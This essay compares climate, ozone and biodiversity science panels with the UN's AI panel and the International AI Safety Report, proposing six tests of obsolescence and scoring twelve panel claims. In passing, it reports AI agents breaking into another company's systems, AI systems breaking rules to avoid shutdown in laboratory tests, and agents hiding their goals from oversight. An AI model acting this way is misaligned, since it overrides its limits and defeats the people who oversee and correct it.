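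Still, some evidence supports Brysse and colleagues. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often more severe than what the IPCC published. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections (2018)* reports that the highest projections in individual studies are generally above the IPCC's. Cautious consensus may explain the difference, but the studies also define their upper limits differently.

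The two explanations call for different remedies. More outspoken reviewers might help with excessive caution, but they cannot calculate the effect of a process that nobody knows how to model. A panel can always list what its figures leave out and say whether each omission probably makes them too high or too low.

For AI, omissions can lead to both underestimates and overestimates. Published test scores understate what AI can do because they leave out the stronger models that companies have not released. METR's time horizons leave out many of the complications of ordinary work, so they can overstate how useful AI agents are. Readers of an AI panel's report therefore cannot assume that the truth is probably worse, as readers of the 2007 sea-level range could have.

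### Keeping up between reports

The climate literature has also grown too large for the IPCC to assess in full. Minx, Callaghan and colleagues have shown that it now runs to hundreds of thousands of papers and is growing far faster than the IPCC's author teams. The 2021 report drew on only about 60 publications per author. Its authors had to leave out most of the literature, and readers cannot easily tell whether they chose well.

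AI has the same problem on a shorter timescale. The NeurIPS conference received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, according to Bommasani, yet he says researchers know very little about what people use the leading AI models for. Better search tools would help the UN Panel find relevant work, but they would not fill gaps like this one, which need new studies.

Since 2001, the IPCC's physical science reports have come out six to eight years apart, so other groups fill the gaps. In 2009, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* reviewed hundreds of papers that had come out since the drafting of the 2007 report, and warned that sea level was rising about 80% faster than the IPCC had projected. The warning was useful, but the review had no regular schedule, so governments could not plan around it.

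A yearly series now updates the main measurements in the IPCC's 2021 report, including emissions, temperature and the human contribution to warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) is the fourth update since 2023. It follows the IPCC's methods as closely as possible (Science Media Centre, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 25*), and more than 70 scientists from 17 countries contributed, including IPCC authors (EU Reporter). Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025 and that warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years.

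The 2026 edition came out on 11 June, a little over five months after the end of the year it covers. If the next edition appears in June 2027, the data will be about 17 months old when they are replaced. The evidence in the IPCC's physical science report will be more than seven years old before a new report replaces it. The yearly series is much faster because it updates a fixed set of measurements with known methods. It does not assess what the measurements mean for coastal cities or farming, and governments do not have to approve a summary.

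The same division of labour would suit a quarterly table of AI figures, as long as the team updating it used the UN Panel's definitions and had steady funding. The climate series has had a contract from the EU's Copernicus climate service since 2026, which should make it less dependent on volunteers.

Updating a judgement is riskier than updating a number. In 2024, a UN secretariat reported in a brief that new studies were raising alarm about a larger and earlier sea-level rise than the IPCC had assessed. Kopp, Drijfhout and colleagues objected in *UN sea-level report misinterprets already-stark IPCC assessment* (2024) that the brief misunderstood the IPCC assessment and gave an unbalanced account of later research. Some of these critics had helped write the assessment, so they were partly defending their own work, but they were also best placed to know what it meant.

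When a panel is silent for years, officials still want to know what has changed. The brief shows that others can step in to tell them, perhaps without the expertise or review that made the original reliable. If the UN Panel says nothing between its annual reports, AI companies and campaign groups will probably tell officials what has changed in AI.

### Ozone

The ozone panels missed the most important event in their field, as did everyone else who relied on theory. In May 1985, Shanklin and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. According to Schmidt, chemists already knew in theory about the reactions responsible but had not thought them important enough to include in their predictions. The discovery came from instruments that the British had kept running at an Antarctic research station since the 1950s.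 NASA's satellites had also recorded the low values, but the agency's software had marked them as probable errors.

In March 1988, 34 months after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole was published, an international panel concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were mainly to blame. Governments had agreed the first limits on CFCs six months earlier, in the Montreal Protocol, so the panel's conclusion came too late to justify them. But it gave governments firmer grounds for tightening the limits, which they did in 1990.

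Scientists later learned how much harm a false alarm can do. In February 1992, NASA warned in a press release that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Its aircraft had found high levels of a form of chlorine that destroys ozone. But the rest of the winter was warmer than expected, the clouds needed for the reactions did not form, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, according to Brysse and colleagues. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another such release until it had "a complete story to tell".

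The chemistry behind NASA's warning was sound, and an Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011 after an unusually long cold spell. But the warning depended on the weather, and the public remembered the hole and forgot the condition. Readers of a short notice from the UN Panel could easily do the same. If the panel warns that AI agents could break out of a certain kind of test environment, it should state what would have to be true for that to happen, preferably in the same sentence.

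The panels did better with the next surprise. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, a team led by scientists at NOAA, a US government agency, reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. They could tell because the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. The ozone panel included the finding in the assessment it released six months later.

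Nearly all of the delay came before the panel was involved. Someone had made and released CFC-11, a banned chemical, for about six years before anyone reported it, partly because distinguishing new emissions from natural variation and from leaks of old foam takes several years of measurements. A campaign group then found Chinese foam factories using CFC-11. In 2019, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply soon afterwards.

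The Hugging Face breach followed a similar course, but much faster. Just as the monitoring stations could not pinpoint the factories that had released the CFC-11, Hugging Face could not tell whose AI agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward five days later. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the UN Panel would have had no network of instruments to trace the agents. To give early warnings, an AI panel therefore needs others to build an equivalent of those stations, such as compulsory incident reports or independent testers inside AI companies.

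### Biodiversity

IPBES, the biodiversity panel that governments set up in 2012, has a shorter record, and much of it is hard to check. In its May 2019 global assessment, it estimated that about a million species of animals and plants face extinction, many within decades. Most of the animals are insects that nobody has counted well, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the estimate was correct.

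One forecast in the same assessment did have a deadline. IPBES expected governments to miss most of the 20 biodiversity targets they had set for 2020. In September 2020, the secretariat of the UN's biodiversity treaty reported that the world had fully met none of them. IPBES was right, but the forecast was easy to make with less than two years left.

IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, published its global assessment in 2019, 14 years after the last comparable one, and the next is due in 2028. Between assessments, governments can use the Red List of threatened species, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature updates at least once a year. The Red List shows which species are in trouble but not which farming or fishing policies would help, so it does not replace IPBES. A frequently updated source and a slow panel can both be useful if they cover different questions.

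### Two earlier AI bodies

In 2018, before governments set up the Safety Report or the UN Panel, Canada and France proposed an international AI panel modelled on the IPCC. The United States resisted, and the result, in June 2020, was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments with expert working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The experts mostly ran projects and wrote reports on particular topics. They did not regularly assess AI's capabilities and risks, so their accuracy is hard to compare with the IPCC's.

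GPAI was more than two years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and governments suddenly wanted to know about general-purpose AI. A year later, at Bletchley, they commissioned the Safety Report from Bengio and a new team of writers. Several of those governments, including the British hosts, were founding members of GPAI and could have asked it to do the work. They did not, which is fairly strong evidence that it was not giving them what they needed.

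In July 2024, GPAI's members agreed to merge it with the AI work of the OECD, which had hosted its secretariat from the start. GPAI's name and some of its projects survived, but it had already been overtaken before the merger. Its experts may have been as good as those on the later bodies, but it had no regular report that ministers waited for, and nobody had to produce one when the technology changed.

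The UN Secretary-General appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. It published an interim report that December and completed its work with a final report in September 2024. Within a year, governments had taken up its two best-known proposals, for a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

The advisory body wanted the panel to publish an annual report, quarterly digests of research, and occasional reports on new risks. The General Assembly made only the annual report compulsory.

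The UN Panel will not necessarily end as these two bodies did, because the advisory body had a single task and GPAI never had to publish an annual assessment. But GPAI shows that an expert body can keep its name, staff and meetings after governments have started taking their questions elsewhere.

### Why AI is harder to assess than climate

The IPCC had time to correct its sea-level projections slowly. The sea rose 3.2 millimetres a year, or about two centimetres in the six years between the 2007 and 2013 reports, so a city that had planned for too small a rise still had decades to build a higher wall. AI time horizons can nearly triple in six months, so an AI panel that made a comparable error would have to correct it before its next annual report.

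Climate also responds slowly to human decisions. In 2007, the IPCC projected sea-level rise under six emissions scenarios, and the average projections for the middle of the century were only two centimetres apart. Scientists could therefore make a useful projection for 2050 without knowing what governments and companies would do. An AI panel can hardly do that for next year, because within months a few companies can adopt a new training method, as they did with reasoning models in 2025, or restrict access to their strongest model.

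The IPCC deals with human choices by giving a separate projection for each path of emissions. An AI panel could similarly describe, for example, what would follow if developers doubled their spending on computing power or stopped releasing model weights. But climate scientists know from physics roughly how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, and the answer will be the same in ten years. Nobody has a comparable law for predicting what an AI system could do with twice as much computing power, and trends from the past few years are a weak substitute.

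The possible harms are also less well defined. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor or an aircraft might fail, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but nobody can do so for a general-purpose AI system that people use for almost anything. Climate science has had surprises too, notably the ozone hole, but AI researchers should expect more because the system they study keeps changing.

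The IPCC's other great advantage is that anyone can check its figures against public measurements from tide gauges, satellites and weather stations. A CFC-11 molecule stays in the air for about 50 years, so other countries can detect emissions even from a secret factory. An AI company, by contrast, can test a model, discover something alarming and delete the results without leaving any evidence that outsiders could find. Forster and colleagues warn, however, that geopolitical and funding decisions threaten some of the satellite and ocean measurements their climate indicators depend on.

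AI panels have one advantage over the IPCC: many claims about AI can be checked within a year. Scientists needed 30 years of satellite data to check the IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection, whereas the UN Panel's July forecast about week-long tasks had come true by November. Governments could learn fairly quickly whether the panel's judgement is good, provided that its members write claims precise enough to check.

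But even a precise warning can be hard to score. Unlike the ice sheets the IPCC studies, AI developers can read what a panel writes about them and respond. If the UN Panel warns that a safeguard will fail and companies replace it in time, the failure won't happen and the warning may look mistaken. Anyone who judges the panel by its record will have to find out whether a harm didn't occur because the panel was wrong or because someone acted on its warning.

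## Testing whether a panel is obsolete

AI changes faster than the panels report. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that METR found in November 2026, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. This makes some claims in the panels' reports out of date, but not others. People often conclude that the panels are therefore useless, but that doesn't follow, because the readers of an out-of-date report may have nothing better.

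### What can survive fast change

Negotiators need shared facts, but those facts don't always have to be up to date. The UN Panel's co-chairs described their July 2026 report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the report's true value lay in how quickly experts from different countries had agreed on core issues. Suppose two delegations are arguing about Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI. The panel reported that countries other than the United States and China had 10% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. If the share is now 12%, neither delegation has much reason to change its position.

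A shared baseline can do harm when governments are negotiating about a number that changes quickly. If delegates in New York in May 2027 all rely on the July report's account of AI agents, they could agree on safeguards for a level of ability that agents had passed months earlier. They would be less likely to notice because they had all read the same report. Errors of wording can spread in the same way. Salvaggio expects the panel's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who design it, to shape policy for years. The baseline is also shared only by governments that accept it, and the United States may not.

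Findings that stay accurate for years are a weaker defence of the panel than they seem. For example, AI will probably still serve most languages badly in 2028, but a finding that hardly changes needs one good report rather than annual ones. Such a finding justifies a standing panel only if somebody has to keep checking it and nobody else will.

The best case for the panel is that it helps states without their own experts. Guterres called the report independent science "available to every government", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that countries that make policy without scientific evidence will be at a greater disadvantage, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). A health ministry with no AI specialist can look up METR's latest figure but may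 not know whether it matters for a rural clinic.

That help would be much less useful if the ministry could use a regional institute or get a reliable summary from an AI system. Officials can already ask a chatbot what the latest research says, and the answer may be more current than the panel's. But they would be relying on a company's product to assess the risks of that company's products. The panel's findings on languages also suggest that the answers would be worst in some of the countries that most need them.

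Even governments with good experts might need an international body to compare incidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted in its first thematic brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. But the panel has no incident reports of its own so far. For the brief, it relied on disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, on METR's investigation and on wider research.

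### Six tests

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) argued that scientific advice influences decisions when the people involved see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it bears on a decision somebody has to make, credible if its evidence and reasoning are sound, and legitimate if the people who produced it treated different interests and views fairly. Improving one quality often weakens another. The UN Panel's briefs, for example, reach governments sooner than its annual reports but get less scientific scrutiny, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

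These criteria are hard to observe directly. The six tests below use things that an outsider could count.

| Test | Warning level | Where to find the data | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim survival | Fewer than half of a report's main claims hold until the next full report | Later research, checked claim by claim | Most of the chosen claims were fast-changing figures, or the panel has already corrected them |
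| Response time | Fewer than half of major events get an assessment before governments take the main decisions about them | Dates of events, assessments and decisions | The facts became public too late for anyone to assess them |
| Missed events | The last report did not describe the development behind more than half of the year's major events, or called one of them unlikely | A list of events that outsiders draw up before they read the report | The event was secret or outside the panel's mandate |
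| Replacement | A government without AI experts could have got over three quarters of the main findings sooner elsewhere, in a form it could use | The panel's references, and interviews with officials | The other source depends on the panel |
| Use | No government gives a finding as a reason for a decision within 18 months of the first report | Laws, negotiating texts and regulators' documents | Officials use the findings without citing them |
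| Support | In one year, the panel loses a fifth of its members or half its money, or most states vote against it | UN records and accounts | The quarrel is about something else |

All six warning levels are judgement calls, not based on research. A panel would fail much sooner if the first were set at 70%.

Claim survival and missed events mainly measure credibility. Response time, replacement and use measure salience, and support roughly measures legitimacy. None of the tests measures conflicts of interest directly. Ahmed's report about the UN Panel's donors would affect the score only if a donor withdrew, a member resigned or governments stopped citing the panel.

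The replacement test matters most because it is closest to the definition of obsolete. Calling a panel obsolete would be unfair unless it failed both the replacement and use tests. The other four tests can show why it failed, or give an early warning.

### Twelve claims, five months on

By early December, the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was five months old, and its newest evidence was about seven months old. The table shows whether twelve of its claims had been overtaken by then. The first seven are about things that change fast, and the last five are about things that change slowly. A claim counts as overtaken if it would have badly misled an official in December, even if it was correct in July.

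| Claim in July | Evidence by early December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best models score 88% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | AI scores 97.6% on the fourth tier and has proved famous open conjectures | Overtaken |
| The length of software tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months | It doubles about every 3.6 months | Overtaken |
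| Agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks | Agents reached tasks of about a week in November | Held |
| Agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeed less often on tasks of eight | Agents can complete much longer tasks | Overtaken |
| AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory settings | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems | Overtaken |
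| Developers restrict access to models that exceed their own risk thresholds | OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities | Held |
| Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code | The claim does not say which developers or what counts as AI-written | Cannot be judged |
| Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share | Some outside evaluators have more access, but by invitation | Held |
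| The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, and China has 15% | No newer count on the same basis seems to exist | Cannot be judged |
| AI serves only a small fraction of the world's languages well | A November brief found similar gaps | Held |
| Research does not allow a clear conclusion about AI's effects on jobs | No study appears to have settled the question | Held |
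| Nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems | The Hugging Face breach fits this | Held |

Mathematics changed the most. The panel's best evidence in July came from difficult problems with known answers. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier of FrontierMath, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A science minister who had read only the July report would have known that AI was very good at hard problems, but would probably not have expected it to solve one that mathematicians had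 failed to solve for 167 years.

The claim about two-hour research tasks was already old when the panel published it. The panel called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had improved since. A careful reader who noticed this caveat still might not have guessed that within five months agents would complete tasks that take people a week. However, Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work showed that those tasks differ from an ordinary week's work.

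The July sentence about laboratories is still literally true. Its example was AI systems that broke rules to avoid being shut down, which is different from what happened at Hugging Face. But in the panel's September press release, Bengio said that the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". An official who had taken the July sentence to mean that such behaviour happened only in experiments would have been wrong.

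Six of the ten claims that can be judged still held after five months, so claim survival was 60%. A lenient judge might round 3.6 months up to four, and might also exclude the claim about research tasks because METR's newer tasks are different. Those two changes would give 78%. A harsh judge who counted both unclear claims as overtaken would get 50%.

All four of the slow-changing claims that can be judged held, but only two of the six fast-changing ones did. If the fast-changing claims keep failing at this rate, about 47% of the ten will still hold when the next report comes out in May 2027, slightly below the warning level. But with so few claims, replacing one could change the result by several percentage points. Someone who wanted the panel to pass could pick more claims about languages, so whoever chooses the claims should do so before looking at the new evidence.

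All four overtaken claims made AI look less capable, slower to improve or less troublesome than it was by December. We would expect this bias from old evidence on a rising trend, and readers can partly correct for it.

The panel has publicly updated one of the four claims, the one about laboratories. The other three concern test scores and time horizons.

Some of the claims that held up have weak evidence behind them. For example, the check on languages relies on the panel's own second thematic brief, which covers how countries can build AI capacity. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary dated 20 November by a network of UN staff, reports large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. It also reports that people can get past a model's safeguards more easily in some of these languages. A study from outside the panel would be a better check.

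### Support

In February, 117 countries voted to appoint the UN Panel's members and two voted against. In late November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a Russian draft resolution that also concerned the panel, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from a Russian legal news agency, describes the draft as supporting the work of the panel and the Global Dialogue. The two votes were on different questions, so the totals alone don't show that the panel lost a great deal of support in those nine months.

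The objections suggest that the vote was more about the draft than about the panel. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Japan voted against the draft, although it is one of the panel's donors. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates that the panel and the Dialogue already had. None of the objections that EconoTimes reports was to the panel's findings.

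Zambia's abstention is a more serious warning. Zambia said developing countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. If they cannot take part, the panel will have more trouble reaching the governments with the fewest alternatives.

The other parts of this test lack data. The panel has not said how much each donor gives, so outsiders could not tell if it had lost half its funding. No public record shows how many of the 40 members are still active.

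The 2026 edition of the Safety Report had nominees from 29 countries, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the report has kept most of its backing despite losing an American nominee. It is unclear whether its sponsors will pay for another edition.

### Use

No government appears to have cited a UN Panel finding as its reason for a decision. A photograph with the article by Tucker and colleagues shows Bengio at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, two days after the first brief came out. His attendance is evidence of access to decision-makers, which is easier to get than influence over them. The panel's 18-month period runs until the end of 2027.

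The Safety Report's 18 months ended in November 2025. By then, its closest link to a law was California's SB 53, which drew on an expert group that had drawn on the report. The press release for the 2026 edition, carried by AAP, said the findings would inform discussions at India's AI summit that month, but a plan to inform discussions does not yet count as use. The Safety Report fails the strict test, though officials may well have relied on it without saying so.

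The UN could easily ask each of the 163 delegations that went to Geneva to name one decision that the preliminary report affected, and to say what they would have read instead. The second answer would also help with the replacement test.

### Replacement

The test of whether a panel is obsolete is whether a government without experts could have found the panel's sources, judged them and put them together by itself. Every panel would fail a test that counted new facts, because nearly every fact in a scientific assessment is available somewhere else first. For example, the UN Panel's charts of AI progress, company revenue and spending on data centres all use data from Epoch AI. Some of its figures on where AI models come from are from the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University.

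A ministry probably could have found at least five of the twelve claims elsewhere, which is well under three quarters. METR and Epoch AI publish newer figures on mathematics and agents than the panel does, and the Safety Report had described the companies' control over test data five months earlier. Claims about jobs and languages are harder to replace. METR does not test whether a clinic's translation tool works in Tigrinya, for example, and a ministry would have had to find the studies itself and then explain why they disagreed.

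The result would be different for Britain, which can ask its own AI Security Institute.

The Safety Report is more at risk of being replaced because it covers the subjects that METR and the national institutes know best. It has not been updated since February, and the UN Panel, which has the same chair, assessed the summer's most serious incident.

### Response time and missed events

Some decisions must be made too quickly for any panel to inform them. Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Security Council in November that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack was under 24 hours, EconoTimes reports. A company repairing its servers needs an alert from a security agency, and faulting a panel for not sending one would be unreasonable. But a government deciding whether to require incident reports usually has months.

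Only one of the UN Panel's responses has been measured, a brief that came 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reached diplomats just before the Security Council meeting, but the European Commission did not need it because it had its own sources. One case with a mixed result is not enough to score the panel. The Safety Report had published nothing on the same incident by 5 December, 137 days after the disclosure.

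Four events since July seem large enough for the test of missed events: the Hugging Face breach, the first week-long tasks by agents, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the weaknesses in cryptography. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had anticipated the first two fairly well. It had warned that existing oversight could not reliably detect agents that hide their goals, and it had predicted longer tasks. It did not warn that AI might weaken cryptography itself, though it had explained how AI found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also did not suggest that AI would soon settle famous open problems in mathematics.

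Two misses out of four is just within the limit, though outsiders might draw up a different list. The panel had not called any of the four unlikely, but it rarely gives probabilities for events, and its September brief gave none for a severe loss of control. Without probabilities, the panel is hard to prove wrong and governments have less to plan with.

| Test | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
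| Claim survival | 60% after five months, above the warning level | Missing |
| Response time | One brief, with a mixed result; too early to score | Fails on the one incident checked |
| Missed events | Two of four, just within the limit | Covers cyberattacks and loss of control; the rest is missing |
| Replacement | Passes for governments without AI experts | Partly replaced |
| Use | None found; the deadline is the end of 2027 | Indirect only; fails |
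| Support | Passes on votes; data on members and money are missing | Passes on state backing; data on money are missing |

On these results, the UN Panel is not obsolete, though it hasn't yet shown that anyone needs it. The Safety Report is closer to obsolete, but that judgement should change if a new edition appears early in 2027 and gives governments information they haven't already had from the UN Panel.

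### What would settle it by the end of 2027

By December 2027, after the New York meeting in May and the review of the Global Digital Compact in September, there should be enough evidence to score all six tests.

The UN Panel would look obsolete if officials in countries without AI experts said they had already got most of the full report's findings elsewhere, and none of them could name a decision it had affected. The negotiations in New York will be especially informative because the delegates are the panel's main audience. If they take their figures from METR, the AI Index or their own institutes and don't use the panel's report, other sources will have replaced it. A report that came out too late for delegates to read would also go unused, so anyone applying this test would need to check the dates before blaming the content.

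One well-documented decision based on a panel's work would be evidence that the panel is not obsolete. The panel's November brief describes test sets that native speakers helped to develop, which let a country check how well an AI system works in its own language. Suppose a health ministry read the brief, tested a translation tool this way and decided against buying it because of the results. The panel would have given the ministry useful information that it had not found elsewhere. Several such cases, in countries without an AI institute, would be strong evidence that the panel was worth keeping, even if half its figures were out of date.

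Some likely events would be very weak evidence that the panel is obsolete, because they don't show whether readers have a better source. The United States may vote against the panel again, critics will dispute another brief, and somebody will point out that a test score in the report is too low.

A year without a new edition or update would be enough to call the Safety Report obsolete. Its 2026 edition would then be almost two years old, and governments would have to get their assessments elsewhere.

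The panels should not score themselves. National science academies could score them, as they did when they reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010. The academies should choose the claims, the events and the officials to interview before the full report comes out, because once a claim has failed, it is easy to find a reason why it was never a main one.

### What to do with a failing panel

The remedy depends on which tests the panel fails. If governments can get its findings sooner elsewhere, it should narrow its scope. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could refer readers to METR and Epoch AI for the latest figures, and spend its own time studying AI in different languages, clinics and schools, and whether rules work. But its plans suggest it will widen its scope. In July, it listed seven possible subjects for briefs: the environment, child safety, governance instruments,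 space, quantum technology, legal systems and financial markets. Its first two briefs were on other subjects. At two briefs every five months, covering all seven would take about a year and a half, on top of the annual reports.

A narrower scope also has a drawback. A panel that had stopped covering fast-moving subjects would not have written about the Hugging Face breach, and countries without experts would have had to rely on the companies' accounts or on METR's technical investigation.

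A shorter cycle would modestly help a panel whose claims fail too quickly. At the rate in the claim check, about 60% of claims would survive a five-month gap between reports, compared with 47% for a ten-month gap, but unpaid members would have to produce twice as many reports. A quarterly table of figures would have dealt with three of the four overtaken claims with much less work. Neither change would help a panel whose reports nobody uses.

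Merging the Safety Report into the UN Panel would make sense if the two kept covering the same topics. They already share a chair and several advisers, and the Safety Report's experienced writing team of more than 30 people could help make up for the UN Panel's shortage of staff time. But a merged body should let the technical team keep its own procedure, because the UN Panel's need for broad agreement would slow it down. Governments would also lose a second, though not fully independent, assessment.

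A merger can also hide a failure, as GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work did. Combining two reports that nobody uses will not attract readers.

An end date is the best remedy for a panel that fails on both replacement and use. The UN Panel's members all finish their terms in February 2029, so the General Assembly could let the panel lapse then unless governments vote to renew it. This would force governments to decide whether they still need it, a decision they can easily put off while donors keep paying.

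An unrelated dispute could end a useful panel. In November, 57 countries voted against a text that mentioned the panel, largely because of other parts of the text. The Assembly could reduce this risk by agreeing on the tests in 2027, asking the academies to publish the scores in 2028, and holding a separate vote on renewal. If the panel did close, the UN should keep its reports online with their evidence dates. It should also find another body to answer questions from governments without AI experts before the secretariat's staff leave.
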